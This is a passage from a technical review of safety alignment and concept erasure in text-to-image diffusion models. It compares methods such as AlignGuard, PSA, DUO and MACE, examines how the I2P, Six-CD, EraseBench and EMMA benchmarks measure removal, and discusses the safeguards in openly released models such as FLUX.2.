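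The methods also received different information. UCE and ESD-u had only a list of names, many of which are ordinary words with harmless uses. AlignGuard had thousands of paired images that showed what was harmful about each concept and what could replace it. Its better result may therefore be due more to these images than to the number of concepts.

The 723 are topics in the training data and the 100 are names to be erased, so the two figures don't measure the same thing either. The experts' results show why the number of topics is a poor measure of what the model has lost.

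### A general shift towards safe images

If each expert had learned to suppress its own list of concepts, it should have worked well on its own category and poorly on the others. The next table shows IP in each category for the unaligned model, that category's expert, the hate expert and the merged adapter.

| Category | Unaligned | Its own expert | Hate expert | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
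| Harassment | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Violence | 0.54 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| Self-harm | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Sexual | 0.54 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Shocking | 0.52 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Illegal | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.04 |

The hate expert reduced IP on sexual prompts from 0.54 to 0.11, a larger reduction than the expert trained on sexual content achieved. It also beat the expert trained for the category in every other category except violence. The self-harm expert did no better on self-harm prompts than any of the other six experts.

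The unaligned model had an IP of 0.51. On average, experts lowered it to 0.16 on the category they were trained on and to 0.19 on the others, so more than 90% of the improvement carried over to categories an expert hadn't been trained on. If the 723 concepts are spread evenly, each expert saw only about 100 of them, yet the hate expert alone lowered IP over all seven categories to 0.14.

AlignGuard also reduced IP on 200 concepts outside its training data, to 0.06 in both Stable Diffusion 1.5 and XL. On the trained concepts, version 1.5 scored 0.07, so training on a concept made no measurable difference. If the 723 trained concepts count as removed, the 200 unseen ones should too, which brings the total to at least 923. It is more natural to say that the model shifted towards safe images in general.

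Liu and colleagues offer another explanation, that the categories share visual features. Blood appears in pictures of both violence and self-harm, and some of the hate prompts contain sexual slurs. This overlap probably accounts for part of the effect, but it doesn't explain why the self-harm expert was so weak on self-harm. It is also a reason not to count the concepts separately, since learning to suppress a single feature such as blood could make dozens of them harmless at once.

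The data-scaling test also fits this account, despite its oddities. With 10 per cent of the data, each concept had only about two pairs, yet IP still fell to 0.10. The merged adapter outperformed every expert in every category, which shows that the experts learned somewhat different things, but these could be different parts of a general tendency.

For a developer, a general shift has a clear advantage over a list because it also covers harmful concepts that nobody thought to include. But it may also affect pictures that are grim but harmless, such as surgery, a war memorial or a scene from a crime novel. Everyday captions describe few such pictures, so a good FID and CLIPScore are weak evidence that the model can still produce them. Liu and colleagues also did not test whether the aligned model can still distinguish a knife in a kitchen from a knife in an assault. The training data do little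 to teach this distinction because the rewritten captions, as in CoPro, omit the harmful concept entirely.

*The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026), an outside evaluation, suggests that AlignGuard makes a model modestly worse at following ordinary prompts. AlignGuard lowered Stable Diffusion 2.1's score from 79.1 to 75.9 on TIFA, a test in which a vision model answers questions about whether a picture contains what its prompt asked for. On prompts designed to get around safeguards, AlignGuard's IP was at most 0.12 in its developers' tests on version 1.5, but the 2026 paper measured an average success rate of 36.5 per cent for such prompts on version 2.1.

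### Personalized Safety Alignment and its retest

Lei, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, found AlignGuard much less effective. They compared it, under its old name SafetyDPO, with their own method, PSA. The table shows IP before and after alignment in the two studies.

| Model and prompts | Liu and colleagues | Lei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
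| 1.5, CoProV2 | 0.51 → 0.07 | 0.43 → 0.36 |
| 1.5, I2P | 0.36 → 0.11 | 0.38 → 0.33 |
| XL, CoProV2 | 0.49 → 0.09 | 0.48 → 0.45 |
| XL, I2P | 0.31 → 0.08 | 0.31 → 0.30 |

On Stable Diffusion XL, AlignGuard reduced IP on CoProV2 by 82 per cent in the first study and 7 per cent in the second. The studies used different training data, because Lei and colleagues retrained the competing methods on Sage, a dataset they had built for PSA, instead of using the released AlignGuard models. The gap can't be due to the detectors, since both groups used Q16 and NudeNet and got similar scores for the unaligned models.

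PSA assumes that people disagree about what is acceptable. A medical teacher, for example, may need pictures that a parent would want to block. Lei and colleagues invented 1,000 users with different ages, religions and health conditions, and had the language model GPT-4.1-mini infer which categories of content each would ban or allow. Their dataset, Sage, contains 44,100 preference examples based on these profiles. The safe picture is preferred when the prompt is safe or the user bans its category. The harmful picture is preferred when the prompt is harmful and the user allows its category.

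The model receives the profile as an embedding u. PSA adds a second branch to each cross-attention layer, which uses the same queries Q from the picture but takes its keys and values from the profile instead of the prompt:

$$Z' = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK_p^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V_p + \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK_u^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V_u$$

Only the second branch is trained, with the DPO loss. It slows the model by about 6 per cent, and each user's profile takes up 16 kilobytes. The strictest of five test profiles, for a five-year-old, reduced IP on CoProV2 from 0.48 to 0.11 in Stable Diffusion XL.

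Sage differs from CoProV2 in two ways that could have weakened AlignGuard. First, its pictures come from FLUX.1-dev, whereas AlignGuard normally trains a model on pictures that the model itself generated. Learning to avoid harmful images in the style of FLUX may do little to stop Stable Diffusion from generating them in its own style. This can't be the full explanation, since PSA used the same pictures for training and did well.

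Second, users' preferences conflict. A violent picture can be the better one for one user and the worse one for another. PSA can learn both preferences because it takes the user's profile as input. AlignGuard doesn't, so the two preferences would partly cancel out. Lei and colleagues don't say whether they removed the examples in which the harmful picture is preferred before retraining AlignGuard.

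Other methods also did badly in this test. In version 1.5, ESD-u reduced IP on CoProV2 only from 0.43 to 0.42, compared with a drop from 0.51 to 0.22 in Liu and colleagues' test. In the XL version, ESD-u and UCE both scored slightly worse than the unaligned model. The set-up apparently put all the retrained competitors at a disadvantage, so the retest is weak evidence about the publicly available AlignGuard models. But it suggests that the recipe depends heavily on its training pairs and may fail with a different dataset.

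Lei and colleagues' other results bear on whether such training removes particular concepts or shifts the model in general. They used a newer vision model, Qwen3-VL, to judge pictures from Stable Diffusion XL. Retrained AlignGuard reduced the share of harmful pictures from 84.2 to 48.5 per cent for concepts in Sage and from 85.5 to 62.1 per cent for 21 concepts outside it. About two-thirds of the effect carried over to new concepts, so training on a concept helped further here, unlike in Liu and colleagues' test.

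PSA is designed to preserve some users' access to harmful images, but it seems to have made them much rarer for everyone. Its most permissive test profile bans only non-consensual content, so the model should have kept drawing most of what the detectors flag. Yet IP on CoProV2 fell from 0.43 to 0.20 in version 1.5.

### DUO: editing the picture instead of the prompt

Park and colleagues applied preference training to harmful images some months before AlignGuard. Their method, DUO, makes more closely matched pairs. It generates an unsafe picture, adds enough noise to blur the details but not the composition, then removes the noise while steering away from the unsafe concept. For nudity, it can also steer towards "dressed". The result is largely the same person in the same place with clothes on, so the model is less likely to learn to avoid people or places that happened to appear in the unsafe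 picture.

DUO also guards against the weakness in the DPO loss that lets a model get worse at both images. Park and colleagues found that the built-in restraint, β, wasn't enough, so they added a second term:

$$L_{\text{prior}} = \lVert \epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_T) - \epsilon_\theta(x_T) \rVert^2$$

Here x_T is pure noise. The term keeps the model's first prediction close to the original model's. At that point the image contains no trace of the harmful concept, so the term doesn't interfere with the unlearning. Without the term, everyday pictures became unrecognisable at low values of β.

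In tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4, removing nudity using DUO with β = 250 barely changed FID (from 13.52 to 13.59) or CLIPScore (from 30.95 to 30.84). A single adapter couldn't remove violence, which Park and colleagues suggest is a more abstract concept than nudity, so they split it into blood, suffering, guns and horror, trained an adapter for each and merged them. Halving β from 1,000 to 500 to strengthen the removal raised FID from 13.37 to 18.28. They also warn that DUO may affect harmless things that look too much like what it removes.

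Liu and colleagues compared AlignGuard with DUO separately because, they say, DUO can't train on several categories. They used Stable Diffusion 1.5 to make one DUO model for violence and one for nudity.

| Model | IP, violent prompts | IP, sexual prompts | FID | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaligned | 0.54 | 0.54 | 69.77 | 33.52 |
| DUO, violence | 0.25 | 0.29 | 76.87 | 31.29 |
| DUO, nudity | 0.36 | 0.42 | 69.96 | 33.38 |
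| AlignGuard | 0.09 | 0.07 | 70.96 | 32.32 |

The prompts come from CoProV2, which favours AlignGuard. Still, the violence model did better on sexual prompts than the nudity model did, and the nudity model did better on violent prompts than on sexual ones. This may be partly because IP counts an image as unsafe if either detector flags it, even if the image contains no nudity. But the spillover resembles that of AlignGuard's experts, even though DUO's pairs are much more closely matched, so loosely matched pairs are probably not the only cause of the general shift.

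### ForceForget: rewards instead of pairs

*ForceForget* (Han and Li, 2026) uses no pairs and, like FlowErase-RL, trains with reinforcement learning. Its only prompts are four sexual terms. One part of its reward, a classifier's neutral score minus twice its pornography score, is much the same as FlowErase-RL's.

With this reward alone, the model could succeed by drawing anything that isn't sexual, so a second part of the reward encourages it to keep the rest of the picture. A captioning model describes each image, a filter deletes the sexual words from the description, and CLIP measures how well the image matches the remaining words. For example, "a nude woman with blond hair" becomes "a woman with blond hair", and the model gets a higher reward for keeping the woman. CLIP also compares the image with a fixed description of a person wearing clothes. Training changes LoRA adapters in the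 cross-attention layers and a small extra layer that handles only the last four of the prompt's 77 token positions. In short prompts these positions are padding, and changing them disturbs the meaning less than changing the first ones.

On the I2P prompts, nudity detections in Stable Diffusion 1.4's pictures fell from 810 to 38 after about 12 hours of training. FID rose from 19.59 to 26.73 and CLIPScore fell from 31.33 to 30.53. A detector still recognised celebrities in 90.7 per cent of the pictures meant to show them, so the model could still draw people. Han and Li report that some harmless pictures were of poorer quality, and note that reinforcement learning can push a model towards a cartoon-like style. Their method also applies the same strength to every unsafe prompt, which may be too strong for mild ones and too weak for extreme ones.

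In a further experiment, the researchers trained the model against both nudity and violence and measured all seven I2P categories with a version of Q16. The share of inappropriate images fell from 34.4 to 12.1 per cent for violence. It fell by similar amounts in categories that weren't in the training, such as hate, which went from 32.5 to 9.5 per cent. The training may have shifted the model's output more generally. MACE, which the paper lists among methods for removing nudity, did about as well in every category, with 11.2 per cent for both violence and hate. An edit aimed at one category can apparently lower all seven, so a fall in all of them doesn't show how many concepts a method has removed.

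Han and Li did not compare ForceForget with AlignGuard or DUO, and they trained against at most two harmful concepts at once. ForceForget is a strong method for removing nudity, but there is no evidence yet that it would work for a list of concepts as long as AlignGuard's.

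## I2P, Six-CD, EraseBench and EMMA: how removal is measured

In one recent benchmark, MACE removed objects much more thoroughly than UCE when the prompt named the object, but slightly less thoroughly when the prompt described it at length. Rankings often reverse like this because each benchmark uses its own prompts, detectors and settings. None of the benchmarks described here tests the removal of hundreds of harmful concepts from one model, so they provide little evidence about how well methods handle long lists.

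### Unsafe prompts and the IP score

The IP score uses two detectors. Q16, a classifier built on CLIP, labels the image as a whole, while NudeNet labels each exposed body part it finds. An image that both detectors flag counts only once. If Q16 flags three of ten images and NudeNet flags two, including one that Q16 also flagged, the IP is 0.4.

Researchers must also decide which of NudeNet's labels count as nudity. Schramowski and colleagues counted only exposed genitalia, while *Six-CD* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2024) also counted exposed breasts and buttocks. Nudity figures from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers used the same labels.

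I2P is the most widely used set of unsafe prompts. Unsafe Diffusion is a smaller set, also written by people. Liu and colleagues compared both with ordinary captions from COCO and with CoPro and CoProV2, two sets written by language models.

| Prompts | Number | Categories | IP |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO captions | 3,000 | – | 0.06 |
| CoPro | 56,526 | 7 | 0.23 |
| I2P | 4,703 | 7 | 0.36 |
| CoProV2 | 23,690 | 7 | 0.43 |
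| Unsafe Diffusion | 932 | 5 | 0.47 |

Unsafe Diffusion has the highest score, but fewer than half of its images are flagged. COCO captions have the lowest, 0.06, which is roughly what false alarms alone would produce.

A simple formula shows how detector errors affect the score. Suppose that a share t of the images is really unsafe, that the detectors miss a share m of those, and that they wrongly flag a share f of the rest. Then

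$$\mathrm{IP} = (1-m)\,t + f\,(1-t), \qquad t = \frac{\mathrm{IP}-f}{1-m-f}$$

If the detectors wrongly flag 6 per cent of safe images (f = 0.06) and miss no unsafe ones, I2P's score of 0.36 means that 32 per cent of the images are unsafe. If they also miss 30 per cent of unsafe images, the share of unsafe images rises to 47 per cent.

False alarms matter most when comparing strong methods. AlignGuard lowered IP on I2P from 0.36 to 0.11, a fall of 69 per cent. Subtracting a false-alarm rate of 0.06 from both scores gives a fall from 0.30 to 0.05, or 83 per cent. If the rate were 0.10, the fall would be 96 per cent. The true rate for I2P is unknown, but it is probably higher than for COCO, because grim but harmless pictures are easier to mistake for unsafe ones.

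Ren and colleagues define a prompt's effectiveness as the share of its images that detectors flag as unsafe. Most I2P prompts score low, especially those for nudity. If a prompt produces nudity in one image out of five, an erasure method has nothing to remove from the other four. The team therefore collected prompts from I2P, Unsafe Diffusion and two other sources, and made a smaller set from those with an effectiveness of at least 80%. This set has 991 prompts for harm, such as violence or suicide, and 1,539 for nudity.

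The smaller set takes less computation and gives similar results, with a correlation of about 0.98 between the two sets across nine removal methods. But the same detectors were used to select the prompts and score the edited models. If Q16 consistently flags some kind of harmless picture, prompts that produce it enter the set as harmful, and an erasure method can improve its score on those prompts only by changing harmless images.

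### A broader test of harmful content

Li, Shi and colleagues designed *T2ISafety*, a benchmark presented in 2025, to widen the range of harms tested and improve the detector. It has 44 categories in three domains: toxicity, privacy and fairness. Toxicity includes violence and hate, privacy includes pictures of public figures and identity documents, and fairness concerns the mix of genders, ages and races when the prompt doesn't specify them.

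Ten annotators labeled about 68,000 images. Two judged each image, and a third joined when the two disagreed. Training ImageGuard, a model that reads images and text, on these labels raised its F1 score from 0.551 to 0.860.

Their comparison shows that a detector can do well on one dataset and badly on others. Multiheaded, an older classifier based on CLIP, had an F1 of 0.942 on its developers' own dataset, but only 0.500 on UnsafeBench and 0.175 on a set of real photographs. On the same three datasets, GPT-4o, a general model from 2024, scored between 0.521 and 0.625, and ImageGuard between 0.683 and 0.704. Newer vision models may do better. Li and colleagues didn't test Q16 or NudeNet, but Q16 also made many errors in UnsafeBench.

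They then used ImageGuard to evaluate four removal methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 1,787 toxicity prompts. The table gives the share of images that ImageGuard classified as unsafe.

| Kind of content | Unedited | SLD | ESD | UCE | MACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 60.9% | 18.1% | 27.3% | 22.9% | 10.1% |
| Hate | 45.7% | 35.2% | 31.9% | 29.5% | 19.8% |
| Humiliation | 46.8% | 35.1% | 39.1% | 36.5% | 17.1% |
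| Violence | 57.2% | 44.1% | 54.2% | 32.7% | 23.9% |
| Illegal activity | 21.4% | 18.7% | 20.0% | 18.0% | 17.7% |
| Disturbing | 52.1% | 36.5% | 42.2% | 34.1% | 31.8% |
| Average | 47.3% | 31.3% | 35.8% | 28.9% | 20.1% |

These results are useful because MACE's developers had tested it on little harmful content besides nudity. MACE reduced every kind of harm, but a third of the disturbing prompts still produced unsafe images. The ranking also differs from the one in AlignGuard's tests, where UCE left more unsafe images than ESD or SLD on every set of prompts.

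However, Li and colleagues didn't measure what else the edited models could still draw, so some of the improvement may come from damage to the models. They also used each method's default settings for unsafe concepts, so the methods may have had different lists of names to erase.

### The harmless part of a prompt

After a developer erases Mickey Mouse from a model, a user who asks for Mickey Mouse eating a burger should still get someone or something eating a burger. Everyday captions can't test this because they don't mention the erased concept. Ren and colleagues wrote two versions of each test prompt, one with the unwanted concept and one without it. They generated an image from the version with the concept, then used CLIP to measure how well the image matched the version without it. They call this the in-prompt CLIP score.

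To check the score, they showed 15 people 50 pairs of images and asked which image in each pair better matched the harmless version of the prompt. The people agreed with the score 87 per cent of the time, and 95 per cent of the time when the two images' scores differed by more than 0.03.

Ren and colleagues tested ten methods, and for all of them, images from mixed prompts matched the harmless text less well than images from wholly harmless prompts did. They conclude that erasure damages the harmless part of a mixed prompt more, but such damage doesn't explain the whole gap. On one image model, EMCID scored 33.2 on harmless prompts and 29.3 on prompts that mixed harmless content with nudity, although 89 per cent of its images for nudity prompts still contained nudity. Removing so little can't have caused much damage. Its score on mixed prompts may be lower because the unwanted concept is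 still in the picture and doesn't match the harmless text.

MACE had the largest falls on both kinds of prompt. Ren and colleagues suggest that MACE's segmentation masks cause this by focusing training on the area the concept occupies and neglecting the rest of the picture. When they erased artists' styles without masks, MACE preserved harmless content well.

Six-CD also shows how results vary with the kind of concept. It covers harm and nudity, 94 celebrities, 100 copyrighted characters, 10 objects and 10 artists' styles. The table gives the share of images in which a detector still found the unwanted content after single edits to Stable Diffusion 1.4.

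| Kind of concept | Unedited | SLD | ESD | UCE | MACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 76.8% | 31.4% | 50.7% | 53.6% | 27.1% |
| Nudity | 81.0% | 41.7% | 12.0% | 10.5% | 3.7% |
| Celebrities | 94.1% | 0.4% | 2.2% | 0.2% | 2.5% |
| Characters | 97.0% | 8.2% | 0.6% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Objects | 93.4% | 8.6% | 8.2% | 9.8% | 7.2% |

UCE removed celebrities almost completely but left more than half of the harmful images. Ren and colleagues attribute this to the nearly unlimited vocabulary for harmful content, which a few names can't cover. False alarms by Q16 may also inflate the figures for harm. The paper's text gives MACE's figure for harm as around 55 per cent, about twice the 27.1 per cent in its detailed results. The detailed results include error estimates and are probably the better source.

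### Up to 100 names at once

Six-CD is the only one of these benchmarks that tests 100 concepts in one model, but that test uses only celebrities and characters. SLD and the negative prompt, which have to fit every name into one text, reduced detections by 20 per cent or less once the list exceeded 50 names. With 100 characters on the list, a detector recognised them in 75 per cent of SLD's images, 81 per cent of the negative prompt's and 0.75 per cent of UCE's.

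UCE heavily damaged the model, and its FID rose sharply with 100 names erased. Ren and colleagues also tested 44 celebrities that the edit should have preserved. With only ten names erased, UCE and ESD considerably harmed the model's ability to generate them. With 50 erased, only EMCID, SLD and the negative prompt preserved them well. However, EMCID removed its targets less effectively than the other methods that change the weights, and SLD and the negative prompt removed almost nothing.

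Computing time also limits some methods. UCE took 48 seconds to erase 100 concepts and MACE took about an hour, while SPM, which trains a small adapter for each concept, took 254 hours. SEGA, which steers away from each concept separately during denoising, took 170 seconds to generate one image while steering away from 50 concepts.

### Damage to related concepts

An edit is most likely to damage the concepts closest to its target. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) introduces EraseBench, a benchmark built around four kinds of relation: objects that look alike (cat and tiger), artists with similar styles (Monet and Pissarro), members of the same category (goldfish and guppy) and things often mentioned together (sun and moon). It has more than 100 concepts, each with over ten prompts and ten images per prompt.

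For every edit, the team used CLIP as a classifier to measure three recognition rates. The erased concept and its paraphrases, such as "kitten" for "cat", should disappear, while related concepts should remain. They combined the results into a harmonic mean, which is low if any one of them is poor. If E, P and R are the three rates in per cent, it is

$$H = \frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{100-E}+\dfrac{1}{100-P}+\dfrac{1}{R}}$$

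The results for objects that look alike, on Stable Diffusion 1.4, were:

| Method | Erased (E) | Paraphrases (P) | Related (R) | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 86.5% | 90.2% | 85.0% | 16.0 |
| ESD | 24.5% | 50.5% | 65.9% | 61.7 |
| UCE | 41.8% | 68.3% | 82.7% | 49.3 |
| MACE | 15.6% | 37.7% | 66.4% | 69.8 |
| Receler | 8.1% | 20.0% | 65.4% | 77.6 |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7% | 39.1% | 64.3% | 69.9 |

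Receler and AdvUnlearn train against difficult wordings of the concept, which probably explains why they erase more. UCE hardly affects related objects, but it also removes the least of the target concept. Its combined score is the worst of the five methods for similar objects, such as cat and tiger, and the best, at 77.9, for things that people mention together, such as sun and moon.

Testing only whether a concept is still recognizable can miss damage to picture quality. In a separate study, 11 people compared images of related concepts generated before and after UCE erased a concept. They mostly preferred the originals for overall quality and saw fewer distortions in them.

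EraseBench includes 12 explicit or sensitive concepts, though some, such as kimonos and tattoos, are hardly harmful. Their related concepts illustrate what a safety edit should preserve: boxing when it targets fighting, veins when it targets blood, and the Venus de Milo when it targets nudity. Amara and colleagues report only combined scores for these concepts, so it isn't clear how well each method preserved the harmless ones.

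Adding related concepts to the retain set can reduce the damage to them, but it can also bring back the erased concept. When Amara and colleagues erased "cat" and added tigers, panthers and other similar animals to the retain set one by one, the pictures of those animals improved, though they remained worse than before the edit. The model also gradually began generating cats again. The paper shows this with example images and does not report how often it happened.

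UCE's formula shows how this can happen. In the earlier two-dimensional example, with a weight of 0.1 on each axis, the erased concept at (1, 0) keeps 9 per cent of its output if nothing else is on the lists. Protecting a similar concept at (0.90, 0.44) raises this to 27.5 per cent. Also protecting one at (0.90, −0.44) raises it to 63 per cent, because the average of the two protected concepts points in the same direction as the erased one. A developer who erases "blood" while protecting both surgery and boxing could have the same problem.

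Amara and colleagues also erased a few concepts together. Images of related concepts had fewer distortions when they erased a concept and its paraphrases than when they erased unrelated concepts. The images' quality score was 78.3 with paraphrases, 71.4 with unrelated concepts and 71.9 after erasing one concept alone.

### Categories, members and attributes

Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, studied 79 everyday objects in 11 broader categories. They combined each object with sizes, colours and materials, as in "small red wooden car", giving 64 prompts per object and 5,056 in total. An edit that erases "car" should remove all 64 versions and leave buses unaffected.

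None of the six methods tested came close to this on Stable Diffusion 1.4. After UCE, CLIP still recognised 30 per cent of the things that should have disappeared and only 67 per cent of those that should have stayed, compared with about 92 per cent for both before the edit. After MACE, the figures were 29 and 55 per cent. Prompts that differed more from the erased name were more likely to bring the object back.

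Erasing the name of a category did little to stop the model from generating its members. After the team used MACE to erase "vehicle", prompts for cars, bicycles and their variants still produced a vehicle 92 per cent of the time, down from 96 per cent. In AlignGuard's main comparison, SLD, ESD and UCE were given only seven category names. If harmful categories behave as "vehicle" did, those methods were unlikely to remove everything in them.

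Erasure can also move an attribute to the wrong object. For example, given a prompt for a wooden bench and a bird, an edited model could remove the bench and draw a wooden bird. Across such prompts, the attribute appeared on the other object in 35 per cent of images before erasure, 52 per cent after UCE and 59 per cent after MACE. Saha and colleagues tested only harmless objects, so their results don't show whether erasing a person from "a bloodstained man beside a car" would leave a bloodstained car.

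Their largest edits erased up to 63 versions of one object. Erasing the versions one after another removed the object more thoroughly than erasing them all at once. They consider this an advantage of gradual erasure but give no figures for how well the gradually edited models still drew other things. In other researchers' tests, ESD and UCE had both collapsed after long sequences of edits, and a collapsed model also stops drawing the target.

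### Indirect wordings

*EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025) tests whether erasure removes a concept or only stops the model from responding to its name. The benchmark has 206 concepts: 79 objects, 50 celebrities, 40 artists' styles, 30 company logos and the seven harmful categories of I2P. The researchers erase one concept at a time, then prompt the model with its name, compounds containing the name, synonyms where these exist, and short and long descriptions that avoid the name, such as a loyal companion with a wagging tail for a dog. They generate 30 images per prompt.

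The next table shows how often detectors still found the erased concept. The EMMA paper instead reports the share of images in which they didn't find it.

| Method | Objects, by name | Objects, long description | Harmful categories, by name | Harmful categories, long description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 94.3% | 76.8% | 52.9% | 39.4% |
| ESD | 10.3% | 38.3% | 19.5% | 29.3% |
| UCE | 17.4% | 26.2% | 37.6% | 33.3% |
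| MACE | 1.4% | 29.5% | 18.6% | 34.5% |

MACE removed almost all objects when the prompt named them, but three in ten images from long descriptions still showed the object. The difference was larger for harmful content. MACE reduced detections by about two-thirds when the prompt named the harmful category, but by only an eighth when the prompt described it. UCE reduced detections only slightly with either kind of prompt.

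These figures are meaningful only when compared with those of the unedited model. When Wei and colleagues used prompts that described a celebrity at length but left out the name, unedited Stable Diffusion drew the right person in 7.5 per cent of images. A method that changes nothing would therefore score 92.5 per cent for erasure on that test.

Erasure damaged related concepts more than random ones here too. After MACE erased an object, the model still drew random other objects in 91.6 per cent of images and similar ones in 79.4 per cent, down from about 94 per cent for both. The losses were larger for styles. UCE reduced recognition of similar styles from 68.7 to 30.2 per cent.

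Some of EMMA's results are hard to explain. Recognition of other celebrities rose from 78.7 to 89.9 per cent after MACE erased one, though there is no obvious reason for erasing one face to improve others. UCE takes between 5.1 seconds (for harmful categories) and 19.8 seconds (for logos) to generate an image, compared with about 2.5 for the unedited model. UCE only replaces numbers in existing matrices, so the extra time probably comes from the software or the hardware load. In Six-CD's timings, UCE was about as fast as most of the other methods.

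Wei and colleagues also compared the coverage of earlier benchmarks. UnlearnCanvas has 80 objects and artists' styles in total and no harmful concepts. It tests the erased concept by name, other concepts chosen at random, image quality and the computing resources needed. The Holistic Unlearning Benchmark has ten celebrities, ten styles, ten copyrighted concepts and three harmful ones, and it adds a test of similar concepts. According to the comparison, neither benchmark includes prompts that describe an erased concept without naming it.

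Separate benchmarks use prompts designed to defeat safeguards, and these can bring back content that ordinary prompts no longer produce.

### Why UCE and MACE change places

The table shows which of the two methods did better in each test when erasing a single concept or, in T2ISafety, unsafe content in general.

| Test | Removed more | Preserved more |
|---|---|---|
| T2ISafety, toxic content | MACE | Not measured |
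| Six-CD, harm and nudity | MACE | UCE |
| EraseBench, similar objects | MACE | UCE |
| EraseBench, similar artists | Nearly equal | UCE |
| EMMA, objects by name | MACE | UCE |
| EMMA, objects by long description | UCE | UCE |
| EMMA, artists' styles by name | Nearly equal | MACE |
| Side-effects study, everyday objects | Nearly equal | UCE |

MACE removes more than UCE in four of the eight tests, UCE removes more in one, and the two are close in the other three. UCE preserves more in six of the seven tests that measured preservation. The choice between them therefore depends on whether a developer cares more about removal or about preserving other pictures. A combined score such as EraseBench's gives each part a fixed weight, so it doesn't show this trade-off.

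Erasing many concepts reverses the ranking in the second column. In the SPEED paper's test, which erased 100 celebrities, MACE preserved other celebrities far better than UCE did. Benchmarks that erase one concept at a time are therefore misleading about which method better preserves a model after a hundred edits.

Results also depend on the test settings. After erasure with UCE, classifiers detected the erased object in 2.6 per cent of images in the developers' own test, 9.8 per cent in Six-CD, 17.4 per cent in EMMA and 41.8 per cent in EraseBench. The tests used different objects and classifiers, and probably different replacement concepts, since Amara and colleagues redirected erased names to an empty prompt. Because the results for one method varied sixteenfold, comparisons between methods are reliable only within a single test.

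EraseBench and EMMA rank UCE and MACE in opposite orders for how well they preserve the styles of similar artists. In EraseBench, CLIP recognised these styles in 61.0 per cent of images after UCE and 49.2 per cent after MACE. In EMMA, a classifier trained on 129 styles recognised them in 30.2 per cent of images after UCE and 58.1 per cent after MACE. The unedited model scored about 69 per cent in both, so a difference in the classifiers' strictness can't explain the reversal. The choice of artists and the settings for each method are more likely causes.

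### What a test of hundreds of harmful concepts would need

AlignGuard's developers tested it on their own 723 harmful concepts, which is the closest thing to a test of hundreds. Their 8,000 test prompts amount to about 11 per concept, too few to show which concepts are gone. With one image per prompt and none of the 11 flagged, the true rate of flagged images for that concept could still be as high as 24 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. With 100 images and none flagged, the limit would be 3 per cent.

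Testing an edited model with a hundred images for each of 723 concepts requires 72,300 images. At about seven seconds per image, the typical speed in Six-CD's tests, this would take one graphics card six days. Repeating the test for five concept lists of different lengths would take a month, or a few days on ten cards, so computing power isn't the main obstacle.

Judging the images is harder. Q16 can't distinguish a stabbing from a car crash. At a false-alarm rate of 6 per cent, the detectors would still flag about six images in a hundred after a concept had been completely removed. The test would need a detector that recognises each concept, and people to check a sample of its decisions. Li and colleagues used far fewer categories and still needed ten annotators to label their images.

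Each harmful concept would also need several kinds of prompt. Some should name the concept and others describe it, and the unedited model should reliably produce it from both. Other prompts should ask for related but harmless content, such as surgery for "blood" or cooking for "knife". Prompts that mix harmful and harmless content would show whether the edited model still generates the rest of the scene.

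The researchers would then have to erase 10, 50, 100, 300 and 700 concepts from separate copies of the same model while keeping the retain set fixed, which UCE's original artist test didn't do. Some harmful concepts should stay off both the erase and retain lists and out of any training data. If these unlisted concepts disappear as often as those on the erase list, the method has made the model safer in general.

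## Openly released image generators: what safeguards do once anyone holds the weights

Anyone who downloads an image model can switch off the filters around it. Safeguards built into the weights last longer, but further training can weaken them, even unintentionally. Developers' own tests suggest that recent combinations of safeguards make harmful images much rarer when someone runs the model as released, but there is no comparable evidence that they stop someone who retrains it.

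### What developers have shipped

Stable Diffusion 1 relied on a safety checker that users could remove. For Stable Diffusion 2, the developers filtered out training images that scored high for unsafe content, but in tests by ESD's developers, this only about halved the number of generated images with nudity. Both versions came out in 2022, before researchers published ESD, UCE or later methods for erasing concepts from the weights.

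FLUX.2, a more recent family of open models from the German company Black Forest Labs, does include changes to the weights. According to the company's *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026), it filtered several categories of nudity and pornography out of the training data, along with known child sexual abuse material. It then fine-tuned the models in several rounds to suppress "certain concepts". The download includes filters, and after release the company looks for misuse and sends takedown requests to websites and businesses.

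The company doesn't name its fine-tuning method or say how many concepts it suppresses, so it can't be compared with MACE, SPEED or AlignGuard on that count. The fine-tuning and the published tests cover two harms: child sexual abuse material and nonconsensual intimate images of real people. For hate, gore and self-harm, the company mentions only filters, mainly on its hosted service.

Black Forest Labs paid an outside firm, Cinder, to test the five FLUX.2 models with about 3,800 prompts for generating new images or editing uploaded ones. People judged the results. The fine-tuning reduced violations by 77 to 98 per cent compared with earlier versions of the same models. For example, a model that had produced forbidden images for 20 per cent of the prompts would now do so for 0.4 to 4.6 per cent. The company also reports less than a tenth as many violations as in other popular open models,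 including some from Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

These are the best published results for safeguards in the weights of a major open release, but the company gives violation rates only relative to the worst model in the comparison, so readers can't tell how often FLUX.2 fails. The company also used Cinder's findings on earlier versions to guide the fine-tuning and then had Cinder test the final version. The models may therefore resist the kinds of prompts Cinder writes better than they resist others.

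The licences add another safeguard for some of the models. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2-dev* model card states that anyone who uses the largest model must run filters or review the images by hand. It also states that the company may check on known deployers at random, but the company can't check on someone who runs the model at home. The two smallest models come under the Apache 2.0 licence, which doesn't restrict what people use them for. One of them, described in Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [klein] 4B Base*, fits on a consumer graphics card. However, the company says its lightest models had the fewest violations in Cinder's tests.

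### How well filtering the training data works

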